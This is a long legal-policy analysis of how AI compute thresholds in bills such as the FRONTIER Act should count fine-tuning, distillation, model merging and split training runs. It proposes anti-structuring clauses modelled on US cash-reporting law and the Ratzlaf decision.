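The FRONTIER Act's definition of "substantial modification" doesn't fit its counting rule. The bill defines the phrase as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature, that calls for a new risk assessment. Many such changes require no training. The definition also covers only frontier models, while the counting rule is used to determine whether a model has become one. Someone who enlarges a model that is still below the threshold, by a method that isn't plainly fine-tuning, could argue that the extra computation doesn't count. Replacing the phrase with "any other computation that changes the model's parameters" would fix this.

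The other problem is that the count includes "the original training run" without saying whose run it was. If a company publishes the parameters of a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, a graduate student who downloads and fine-tunes it has arguably "trained" a frontier model. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have avoided this by treating a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The Commission's one-third test has a similar effect in Europe.

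Casper and colleagues would exempt free open resources, since their records are often incomplete and anyone can already obtain the capabilities. They would still count anything the developer itself released openly within, say, six months before starting the new model. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it with the count reset to zero. They do not settle what to do about open models already above the threshold.

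### How capability can rise while the count does not

Fine-tuning is the simplest way around a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, so that ordinary adaptation is exempt. They base this figure on pre-training research in which a model's error is roughly proportional to compute^(−0.15). They treat a 2% drop in error as the smallest that is clearly not noise. This drop requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%.

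The calculation assumes that an operation in fine-tuning adds about as much capability as one in pre-training, which is often wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, made this point in a 2025 essay with policy writers from Google DeepMind. OpenAI's o1 probably had less than 10% more training compute than GPT-4o, the model that Epoch AI believes it was built on. Yet o1 scored 77% to GPT-4o's 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 95% to 50% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. Some of the gain came from o1 computing for longer on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition through reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

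A 15% allowance would therefore exempt some of the most productive computation. It would also let a developer train a base model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, add 14% more training to reach 1.08 × 10^26, and still report 9.5 × 10^25. An allowance makes sense for deciding when a different company takes on duties for a model it has adapted. For the original developer, every operation should count, as it does in the American texts. Even then, the total for a model like o1 would rise by less than 10%, which would barely reflect the improvement.

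Developers can reuse earlier models in other ways. In kickstarting, trained agents demonstrate a task to a new agent, which may end up better than they are. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which the new agent needed about a tenth as many steps to match an agent trained from scratch. In a related method, reincarnation, a reinforcement-learning system starts from earlier training work. This cut the compute needed to match the older system by 10 to 15 times and the compute needed to beat it by 2 to 5 times. Both results are for reinforcement-learning agents, so they are weak evidence about large language models.

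Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it. The compute savings that Pistillo and Villalobos collected range from 20% to 76%, mostly on small models such as BERT and GPT-2. They suggest lowering the US threshold to 5 × 10^25 for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest saving. But a developer that expands a model and honestly counts the compute from both stages is training more efficiently, not evading the threshold. Lawmakers can handle this as they handle other efficiency gains, by adjusting the threshold for everyone.

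Developers sometimes train two versions of a model separately and merge them by combining their parameters. Erben and colleagues point out that the compute adds up while the capabilities do not rise in proportion, so the count overstates what the merged model can do. Two models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each would merge into one with a count of 1.2 × 10^26, though it might be only slightly better than either. The count should still include both, because otherwise developers could easily stay under a threshold by splitting a run and merging the results. If both versions came from the same pre-trained model, the rule should count that shared stage once.

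Finally, a developer can spend computation when the model is in use. A model can generate many answers and pick the best, or work through a problem at length before replying. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times as much per request can replace a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They propose adding the equivalent to the training count. On their figures, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally needs about 10^11 per request, and at 10^14 per request the law would treat it as a 10^26 model. (Their own example goes up to 10^15 but treats the increase as a thousandfold.)

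This would not work in a criminal statute. Customers often decide how long a model works on a request, so their choices could push a model over the threshold after release. The European recital covers only computation before deployment, and Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thinks that covering the real source of a reasoning model's abilities would stretch the Act's word "cumulative" quite far. Epoch AI adds that tools matter too. Anthropic's Claude Code makes the underlying model much better at programming by giving it access to software and files without further training, so a count of training operations would miss the improvement.

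### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before choosing each token, it gives a probability to every token it knows. In the classic form of distillation, the student learns from these probabilities instead of from finished text. Take the words "The doctor prescribed". Ordinary text shows the student one continuation, such as "antibiotics". A teacher might give "antibiotics" 40%, "rest" 15% and "gravel" almost nothing, which tells the student much more. Training then reduces

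loss = −Σ p_teacher(w) × log p_student(w),

with the sum taken over every possible next token w. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Distillation in the strict sense requires access to the teacher model's output probabilities, which companies rarely give outsiders in full. Someone who can only use a chatbot or a paid interface can still collect its answers and train on them as ordinary text. Epoch AI classes this second method as synthetic data generation, but companies and politicians usually call both methods distillation, so a statute should name both.

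A student model learns to imitate its teacher on the kinds of prompts in its training set. It doesn't receive the teacher's parameters, so it may miss abilities that none of the prompts drew out, and a much smaller student can store less of the teacher's knowledge. The student may also fail to inherit the teacher's safeguards, for example if its training set contains no refusals of dangerous requests.

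Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can cut compute by up to ten times, but some of their evidence concerns the student's size, and a model ten times smaller does not necessarily take ten times less compute to train. In their direct comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a cut of two and a half times. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher.

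DeepSeek provided some of the clearest public evidence on distillation in January 2025, when it released six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model. On one mathematics competition, R1 scored about 80%, the distilled model with 32 billion parameters about 73%, and the one with 1.5 billion about 29%. All six began as open models from Alibaba or Meta, so training on R1's examples added to those companies' pre-training rather than replacing it.

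Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek's V3 model to show how a narrow count can mislead. DeepSeek put V3's training cost at under $6 million, which left out the reasoning model used as a teacher, though DeepSeek did say that the figure covered only the official training run. A counting rule also needs to address models with shared ancestors. The released R1 was built on V3's pre-trained base, so adding each model's full history to the other's would count the same computation twice. DeepSeek's models show how well distillation works, but none of them came near 10^26 operations, even with their teachers included.

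OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Both accusations come from competitors with a commercial interest, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much capability the student models gained.

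The accusation does show that a rule would achieve little if it counted only the computation used to generate outputs. Suppose each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, or 32 billion in all, and the teacher was the size of Llama 3 405B. Generating those tokens would take roughly 2.6 × 10^22 operations, at about two operations per parameter for each token. Even if the real teacher were ten times larger, the total would be under 0.3% of a 10^26-operation threshold.

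### Whether to count the teacher

Epoch AI notes that current policies typically count only the student model's training run, although the teacher's compute largely determines what the student can learn. That is the argument for counting the teacher's compute too. If a company could sell student models without ever reporting the teacher, it would have a strong reason to do so.

The main objection is that the rule covers harmless small models. Suppose a company uses its 2 × 10^26 teacher to train a small phone assistant with 10^22 operations. If the teacher's compute counts, the assistant is treated as a 2 × 10^26 model. The American definitions exclude narrow tools such as spam filters, but a general assistant would qualify however weak it was, so under a ban someone could go to prison for making one. Companies often distil large models into small ones, mostly because small models are faster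 and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, used a larger model called Behemoth to help train its smaller Llama 4 models.

The law must also define how much of a teacher model's output a new model can train on before the teacher's compute counts toward the new model's total. Web pages now contain a lot of AI-written text, and DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that V3's web data included answers from OpenAI's models. If any amount of that output added all of the teacher's compute, almost every new model would exceed the threshold.

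Pistillo and Villalobos offer two solutions. The first is to cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, but that would also cover the phone assistant. The second is to lower the threshold tenfold for students, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in Europe, which would cover the student in the example but not the phone assistant. The factor of ten is doubtful, though, for the reasons given above. If distillation reduced compute by a factor of two and a half, the US threshold for students would be 4 × 10^25, and the student in the example would fall below it.

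For a criminal statute, a combined test seems better. The teacher's training would count only if three things were true:

1. The student's own training and the generation of its data took more than 10^25 operations together.
2. The teacher's outputs made up a substantial part of the student's training material.
3. The developer or an affiliate trained the teacher, or the developer knew that the teacher was above the line.

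The student in the example would then have a total of 2.25 × 10^26, while the phone assistant would stay below the threshold. The third condition is needed because companies often keep their training compute secret, so a customer who buys outputs may be unable to work out the teacher's count. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates then, which is fair for a report but risky as the basis for a conviction. The 10^25 floor would still miss a small student that is dangerous in one field. Lowering the floor would bring back the harmless models, so catching that student requires a test of what the model can do.

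Distillation is harder to count when the teacher is a free, open model. If the teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations were an open model from another company, Casper and colleagues would exclude its compute, and an identical student's total would be 2.5 × 10^25 operations. One reason to treat identical students differently is that a student adds less danger when anyone can already download the stronger teacher.

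### The FRONTIER Act's clause on derived models

The FRONTIER Act addresses distillation only in the emergency orders described earlier. An order against a frontier model also applies to any model, of any size, that someone develops after the order is served and trains "in substantial part" on the restricted model's "outputs, weights, or internal representations". The clause therefore covers the phone assistant, but orders are temporary, and the Secretary can exempt harmless models in the order itself.

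A separate clause covers modified versions of the restricted model, including fine-tuned and merged ones, whether they were made before or after the order. So an order would stop the developer from using a version it fine-tuned last year, but not a student it distilled last year, even if the two were equally dangerous. The distillation clause is also unclear about a student that was still being trained when the order arrived. The bill should say whether "developed after service" refers to the start or the end of training.

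Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters are public, in March. The Secretary restricts it in June, and in July an unconnected university trains a student model on its outputs. The student fits the clause, but an order binds outsiders only if they know of it and act "in concert or participation" with the developer or its affiliates. This resembles the federal rule on injunctions, which generally doesn't bind people who act independently. The university has read about the order but isn't working with the company, so it probably commits no offence. The same is true of a competitor that extracts outputs through fraudulent accounts, since it is working against the developer. The clause therefore misses the kind of distillation that companies complain about most.

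This limit is reasonable for open models, because an order that made criminals of everyone who had downloaded a public model would be unfair and almost impossible to enforce. For extraction, Congress could separately prohibit knowingly training on a restricted model's outputs after the Secretary has published the order. The bill requires publication only of final orders, so the offence could not take effect while an order was still provisional.

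A student model may be trained only partly on a restricted model's output. Caputo reports that leading models seem to train on around 15 trillion tokens. Suppose a developer under an order pre-trains a new model on that much web text, then post-trains it on 40 billion tokens, 32 billion of which came from the restricted model. The restricted model supplied about 0.2% of all the tokens but 80% of those used in post-training, which may produce much of the new model's reasoning skill. A defendant facing ten years in prison would argue that the 0.2% is the relevant share, since the bill doesn't say which one matters.

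Another uncertain case is a restricted model that only grades other models' answers. Erben and colleagues describe how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained its Tülu 405B model. Several models answered a set of prompts, another capable model graded the answers, and the training favoured the better answer in each pair. If the grader is a restricted model, the student is not trained on any text the grader wrote, but the grades are "outputs" and they shape everything the student learns in that stage.

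A definition could settle both cases by, for example, treating a student as trained in substantial part on a restricted model if that model wrote or graded at least a quarter of the material in any stage after pre-training. It could also set a minimum quantity so that a few hundred examples don't count. Any fraction is somewhat arbitrary, but a developer can check before training starts whether the material reaches it.

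## Adding up training runs that have been split

A developer needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a model. It splits the work into three stages of 4 × 10^25 and rents chips from a different cloud provider for each. Each later stage continues from the model saved at the end of the previous one, so the result is essentially the model that an unbroken run would have produced. Each provider handles 40% of a 10^26 threshold. The law applies only if it adds the stages together, and enforcement depends on whether anyone outside the company can tell that they belong to the same training run.

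### Ways to split or disguise a run

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) sorts compute structuring into three categories. It uses "workload" to mean a single job that a customer runs on rented machines.

- Sequential workloads: the developer trains in stages, as above. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward and affordable kind, because the technical work hardly changes and only the logistics do.
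- Disaggregated workloads: several accounts or providers train copies of the model at the same time on different data, and exchange updates to keep the copies in step. The experiments they cite used models of up to 1 billion parameters on four servers, which is far below frontier scale.
- Masking: the developer makes training look like something else, such as answering customers' requests or simulating the weather.

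A counting rule can deal with sequential and disaggregated workloads, but not with masking, because nobody recognises masked work as training. Masking also usually means deceiving a provider or a regulator, so it looks much more like ordinary fraud than splitting does. Splitting often has an innocent explanation. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that large companies want to train across several sites because a single site may not have enough electricity.

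### Whether anyone would notice

Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting compute structuring is probably both feasible and practical. Splitting a run does not reduce the computation it needs, and a developer trying to disguise the run can add fake activity but cannot remove the real computation. Copies trained side by side also have to exchange data. Anyone who held every provider's records could therefore, in principle, match the parts of a split run.

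The conclusion rests on some assumptions about the cloud industry:

- Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can measure how customers use the machines without reading their code or data.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers share records of large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months. (Seferis and Fist put a typical run at about 100 days.)

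Seferis and Fist analyzed the method but did not test it on a provider's real records, and they note that the public datasets of cloud workloads are not representative of frontier training.

The weakest assumption is that providers share their records. Seferis and Fist say that this sharing is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is getting the United States, Europe and China to cooperate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes detection as challenging when providers do not share information. In the example, each provider has a record of 4 × 10^25 operations. If one of them is in a country that does not take part, the combined record shows 8 × 10^25, which is still under the threshold. A stage that the developer runs on its own chips would also be missing from the combined record, so a reporting duty should cover companies that run their own data centres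 as well as those that rent them out.

The method groups workloads by customer, so the records need to show who controls each one as well as its name and billing address. Otherwise, three subsidiaries of one company would look like three customers.

The 18-month assumption is reasonable for detection but would be a mistake in a statute. Seferis and Fist would accept a system that forced a developer to spread its training over three years or more, because the leading models would be more capable by then. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when better models exist. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act set no time limit on the computation they count, and drafters should do the same.

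Seferis and Fist also deliberately flag too many workloads, because they think missing a dangerous run is worse than inspecting a harmless one. This is fine for choosing where to inspect, but a flag proves very little by itself, and what records can prove in court is a separate problem.

They identify one case in which the method fails. If developers could train the parts of a large model almost independently and combine them at the end, there would be little traffic between the parts to detect. Their evidence that this does not yet work at scale comes from experiments published in 2023 and 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026) and Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) return to the question and conclude that regulators cannot safely assume dangerous training will always need large, visible clusters.

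### What to add together

An aggregation rule adds up the compute used in separate runs before comparing the total with the threshold, regardless of why the runs are separate. The total can be per workload, per model or per developer. The table compares the split run with thirty unrelated small models trained by one company.

| What the law measures | One model in three stages of 4 × 10^25 | Thirty separate models of 4 × 10^24 |
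|---|---|---|
| Each workload | 4 × 10^25, not crossed | 4 × 10^24, not crossed |
| Each model over its whole history | 1.2 × 10^26, crossed | 4 × 10^24, not crossed |
| Each developer with its affiliates | 1.2 × 10^26, crossed | 1.2 × 10^26, crossed |

Measuring each workload separately fails in the example. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have made data centres check the identity of customers who used enough computation to train a covered model. None of the three providers would have had to make the check, although their customer was training a model well above 10^26. According to Hyperdimensional, anyone who wants to avoid the check can work out from a rule like this how small to make the pieces. A cap on the size of a single cluster has the same weakness. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends combining such caps with a way of tracking total computation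 over time.

If the law counts all the compute used on a model over its history, the number of providers doesn't matter. The developer has used 8 × 10^25 operations after two stages and crosses the threshold halfway through the third. If it planned all three stages from the start, it may owe duties even earlier, because California's definition also covers a developer that "intends to use" the qualifying amount.

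The American wording, which counts "the original training run" and later changes such as fine-tuning, still leaves some room for argument. A prosecutor would say that a paused and resumed run is one run. The defence would say that the original run ended with the first stage, and that more pre-training is not fine-tuning. Counting any computation that changes the model's parameters, as suggested earlier, would settle the question.

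Counting all the computation a developer uses would catch split training runs, but a ban based on that total would be far too broad. A company that trains thirty small models could exceed the limit without doing anything that a law about dangerous models should punish. Laws and proposals that focus on developers therefore usually use financial measures, and only to decide who has to report.

### When several companies train one model

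Counting compute for each model can still fail if more than one company does the training. Suppose three subsidiaries of the same group carry out one stage each, passing the unfinished model along. The U.S. House of Representatives text counts the original run plus modifications that "the developer" applies. Read literally, the count for the subsidiary that finishes the model includes its own 4 × 10^25 and the 4 × 10^25 of the original run, but not the middle stage, because a different company did it. The total is 8 × 10^25.

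The bill adds affiliates together only when it measures revenue and spending. The basic definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention affiliates, and a group cannot be a "large frontier developer" unless it contains a frontier developer. California's definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, have the same structure.

A better rule would count all computation used to train the model, or any earlier version or component of it, by the developer, its affiliates or anyone who agreed with them to help train it. The subsidiaries' total would again be 1.2 × 10^26. The total would be the same if three unrelated companies agreed to do one stage each, a case that a rule limited to affiliates would miss. The statute should separately say who owes the duty. The natural choice is the company that directs the training or controls the finished model, because a contractor hired for one stage may know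 nothing about the others.

The hard cases involve companies that had no agreement with each other. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, describe models that one company pre-trains, another fine-tunes and a third trains further with reinforcement learning. They ask how a developer that builds on other companies' models is supposed to find out how much compute those companies used.

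Suppose a start-up buys a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and adds 5 × 10^25 of its own. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but the start-up can know this only if the seller discloses the model's training compute. A statute could require anyone who sells or licenses a large model to state that figure, and let buyers rely on it unless they know it is wrong. A seller that understated the figure would then be the one at fault. The exemption that Casper and colleagues propose avoids the problem for free open models from unconnected developers.

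It can also be unclear what counts as one model. Appenzeller and Perault mention image generators that combine an OpenAI model with a separate one that turns noise into pictures, and systems in which a "judge" model picks the best answer from several others. One workable test is to add the parts' training computation only if the developer trained them together or merged their parameters. If computation were also added for separate models that only pass text or images to one another, almost any product that uses several models could exceed the threshold.

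Under that test, a developer could train twelve models with 10^25 operations each and run them together as one system, and no model would come near 10^26. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that many small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. Casper and colleagues note a related difficulty, that two legally distinct models may differ only by a little fine-tuning. They suggest that lawmakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead, but leave the details to others.

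### Counting the developer's spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, propose applying the law to companies based on their AI spending. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and say that a legislature could count spending on compute alone.

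Under this test, a company that spends $2 billion a year on AI is covered whether it trains one model or twenty, and whichever providers it uses. Most of the counting questions from the previous section also disappear, because spending on failed runs, synthetic data and teacher models is all research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, so the law would need fewer updates.

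A per-model cost test lacks these advantages. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final run for one of DeepSeek's distilled models cost under $1,000, while the research behind it, including Meta's work on the underlying Llama model, may have cost close to $1 billion. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's RAISE Act at first required $100 million in compute costs as well as a minimum number of operations, but the March 2026 amendments removed the cost requirement.

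The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches, with the compute threshold for the basic duties and tests of revenue and spending for the heavier ones:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual audit, registration |
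| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing review by a licensed outside verifier |

The three-year period makes it harder to avoid a tier by spreading out spending. A developer that spends $400 million a year for three years reaches the bill's $1 billion threshold but would never meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's yearly test. The bill also counts spending regardless of how the company accounts for it, so recording a purchase as a long-term asset does not remove it from the total.

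But the company can lose this status, because the bill recalculates the totals on the first day of each month. Suppose that a developer with enough revenue spends $100 million a month during 2027 and nothing afterwards. On 1 March 2030, the previous 36 months still include ten months of that spending, exactly $1 billion. On 1 April they include only nine, and the developer stops being "large" even if millions of people still use its model. The bill could prevent this by keeping a developer in its tier for as long as it deploys or uses a frontier model.

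### Developers without sales

Tests based only on revenue, such as the $500 million threshold in the state laws, don't cover a developer funded by investors rather than sales. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised billions of dollars in 2024 and 2025 without selling a product. Whatever such a company trains, it can't be a "large frontier developer" without revenue, so an offence of operating without the New York or Illinois disclosure statement would not apply to it.

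The FRONTIER Act only partly closes this gap. A company with no sales must still file the basic reports, but the large tier covers only companies that meet both the revenue and spending thresholds. A company that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would therefore not have to register, publish a safety framework or pay for an audit. Removing the revenue condition from that tier would close the gap.

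Appenzeller and Perault, who work at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, want revenue to be the test. They argue that companies with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors, while others often can't. That is a fair reason to exempt small companies from an expensive audit, but a poor reason to exempt them from registering a large model, since filing a form costs very little. Proposals also differ widely on how much revenue counts as large. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold and a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold.

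### The case against developer-based triggers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, argues that thresholds based on the developer are generally undesirable. A test of company size can miss a small developer with a powerful model, such as DeepSeek, and can cover a large company that does little AI work. Measuring AI spending instead largely solves the second problem but not the first.

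At the earlier estimate of around $100 million for 10^26 operations, the whole split run costs about $120 million. A company that raised $300 million to train that one model would cross the compute threshold but stay far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion. Their test covers a big company even if it splits the run, but misses a small company that trains the whole model in one run.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same objection. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule that covers only the biggest spenders may not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, which seems right. But a criminal law aimed at the most dangerous models can't leave out a dangerous model just because its developer spent little on it.

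Developers can also split their companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to be able to deal with this, since American law already has ways of looking past corporate boundaries. Courts can pierce the corporate veil, holding owners liable for a company's debts or wrongs when they have abused its separate status. Labour law can treat several companies as one employer if they share ownership, management and operations. Only a few companies could plausibly be at the frontier, so a sham division would probably be easy to spot.

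This is less reassuring in a criminal case, where people should know beforehand which companies the law will treat as one. The statute should define common control itself, more carefully than the FRONTIER Act does. Because of the faulty definition of "affiliate" described earlier, a developer that spent $600 million and had a directly owned subsidiary spend another $600 million could argue that the two amounts should not be added together. Unrelated companies that pool their work are not affiliates under any definition based on control, so a spending test would need the same wording about agreements as the compute count.

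Spending can be hard to measure. The FRONTIER Act counts "amounts paid or incurred", but cloud companies sometimes provide chips to AI developers in return for shares, and a developer could claim that it paid nothing for the chips. Counting the market value of any compute a developer receives would rule out that claim.

Spending $1 billion on research is also not suspicious in itself, so a spending test would make no sense as the central element of a ban. It works better for deciding which developers must certify their compute totals, as suggested earlier. A legislature could require developers above a spending line to report, every three months, the running total for each model in training, including stages that affiliates and partners carried out, and keep the threshold for each model as the trigger for the heavier duties. The developer in the opening example, if it spent enough to be covered,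 would have to report 4 × 10^25 and later 8 × 10^25, and the regulator would know about the third stage before the model's total reached the threshold. A small company with a single large run would not have to file, so the regulator would still need cloud providers' records to find it.

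## Writing an anti-structuring clause on the model of cash-reporting law

A developer that needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations can split them equally among three cloud providers, so that none handles a job above the 10^26 threshold. American banks began reporting large cash transactions in the 1970s, and customers could similarly avoid a report by depositing their money in smaller amounts. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions for that purpose.

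A legislature could copy the cash-structuring offence into an AI law with few changes, but it would work badly there. Its wording covers some conduct that an AI law should leave alone, and tax investigators have used it to seize money that restaurants and petrol stations had earned lawfully.

### What banks report and what customers may not do

A bank must file a report with the Treasury when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. The statute also lets the Treasury require reports from customers, but the Treasury chose to put the duty on banks alone.

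Under an aggregation rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a bank must treat multiple cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in cash in or cash out during one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution, according to the eCFR's *Aggregation*. The customer's motive doesn't matter. But the rule covers only one bank and one day, so a customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday triggers no report.

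Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, covers that customer. It forbids anyone, "for the purpose of evading" the report, to cause a bank not to file it or to file one with a material omission or misstatement, or to structure a transaction. It also forbids attempting any of these acts or helping someone else to structure. Parallel rules apply to cash paid to ordinary businesses and to money carried across the border, and the eCFR's *Structured transactions* repeats the main prohibition as a regulation.

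The regulations define structuring broadly. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that American bank examiners use, quotes the definition, which covers one or more cash transactions "in any amount" and "in any manner", at any number of banks and on any number of days, if the purpose is to evade the report. No single deposit has to be reportable, and the money can be lawful.

The Senate committee that reported on the 1986 provision gave some examples, which the last three rows of this table follow:

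| What the customer does | Does a bank report it? | Is it structuring? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits $18,000 at once | Yes | No |
| Buys a $9,000 cheque at each of two banks to prevent a report | No | Yes |
| Does the same for some other reason | No | No |
| Splits $2,000 into four parts | No | No, since the whole sum was never reportable |

A prosecutor must prove that the accused structured the transactions, knew that banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to evade that report, according to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to ten years, and the fine doubles, if the accused was also breaking another federal law or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving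 more than $100,000 in a year. The government can also seize and keep the money.

Congress needed a separate structuring offence because general criminal law had proved unreliable. Before 1986, prosecutors charged customers who split cash transactions with concealing facts from federal agencies and causing others to commit offences. Some appeal courts upheld the charges, while others held that customers had no duty to avoid splitting their transactions. Courts would probably disagree in the same way if prosecutors used ordinary fraud law against split training runs.

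### The man with $100,000 in cash

The main dispute about the offence has been whether the accused must know that structuring is itself illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this question in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994).

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Nevada casino, which gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino had to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could take a cashier's cheque (a cheque that a bank draws on its own funds) without reporting it. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks told him that they also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought cheques for $9,500 each at different banks and paid off $76,000 of the debt. When he and his wife tried to buy two cheques at one bank and learned that it would file a report,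 they cancelled the purchase.

Ratzlaf admitted that he had divided the money to avoid the reports. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him for this if he knew about the banks' duty to report, even if he didn't know that structuring was a crime. The jury convicted him, and an appeal court agreed with the judge.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. At the time, the penalty applied only to a person "willfully violating" the ban on structuring. Justice Ginsburg reasoned that the ban already required a purpose of evading the report, so "willfully" had to require something more, namely knowledge that structuring was unlawful. The government argued that nobody structures cash innocently. She gave the counterexamples of a small-business owner who brings $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and people who fear that a bank's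 reports will attract burglars or inform a former spouse. She also pointed out that the law often allows people to divide transactions. Under an 1862 tax on cheques of $20 or more, for example, a person who owed $20 could lawfully avoid the tax by paying with two cheques for $10.

Justice Blackmun's dissent relied on the general rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. He thought Ratzlaf acted wilfully because he knew about the reports and set out to prevent them. He also rejected the comparison with tax avoidance, because a person who arranges to owe less tax is using the system as Congress built it, while one who structures cash "completely deprives the Government of the information" that the reports exist to provide. He predicted that requiring proof that defendants knew structuring was illegal would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible, but Ginsburg thought juries could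 infer that knowledge from their conduct.

Blackmun's prediction was closer to what happened. In closed investigations, agents generally had no evidence that suspects knew structuring was illegal, and prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors. Courts applied the ruling retroactively, and many people already convicted filed petitions. Congress removed the wilfulness requirement from structuring prosecutions in September 1994, eight months after the decision.

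The dispute arose because one general word, "willfully", covered a whole group of offences. A drafter can avoid such a dispute by stating what the accused must know. The word causes less trouble in the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, because a person who disobeys an order after receiving it can hardly claim not to know that disobedience is forbidden.

Blackmun's distinction fits AI better than it fits cash. A developer that trains a smaller model to stay under a threshold has only the smaller model, so the authorities miss no information they were meant to have, whereas one that splits a large run still builds the large model and keeps them from finding out.

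### How strong the purpose must be

The American statute doesn't specify whether evading the report must be the only purpose, the main one or one of several. Other countries have been more exact.

AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, defines structuring as splitting a transaction with "the sole or dominant purpose" of avoiding a report. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 142 Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act* reproduces the offence, which carries up to five years in prison. It applies to anyone who is a party to two or more non-reportable transactions if it "would be reasonable to conclude" that the person arranged them for that purpose. The court considers the size and total of the transactions, the time between them, their locations and any explanation. An accused person can escape conviction by proving that the purpose was something else. (The Australian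 scheme changed on 31 March 2026, so a drafter should check the wording now in force.)

South Africa's *Financial Intelligence Centre Act* (2001), as published on acts.co.za, goes further by covering anyone who conducts two or more transactions with the purpose, "in whole or in part", of avoiding a reporting duty.

Suppose Ginsburg's shopkeeper goes to the bank twice a week mainly because she doesn't want $19,000 in the shop over the weekend, and partly to avoid a report. She would be guilty in South Africa but not in Australia. In the United States, a prosecutor could argue that evasion need only be one of her real purposes, and she could reply that a person with a good business reason isn't structuring. Blackmun thought the US statute might not cover her.

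The Australian rule therefore forbids less but is easier for a prosecutor to use. The Crown needs to show only that it is reasonable to conclude the accused had the forbidden purpose, and the accused must then disprove it. An American legislature should adopt the purpose test but not this method of proof. Since *In re Winship* (1970), the Supreme Court has read the Constitution to require prosecutors to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and purpose is the central element here.

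### Seizures from lawful businesses

Most of the trouble with the American offence has come from civil forfeiture rather than prison sentences. Civil forfeiture allows the government to keep property involved in an offence without convicting or even charging anyone. The government needs probable cause to seize the money. To keep the money, it must then show only that structuring was more likely than not.

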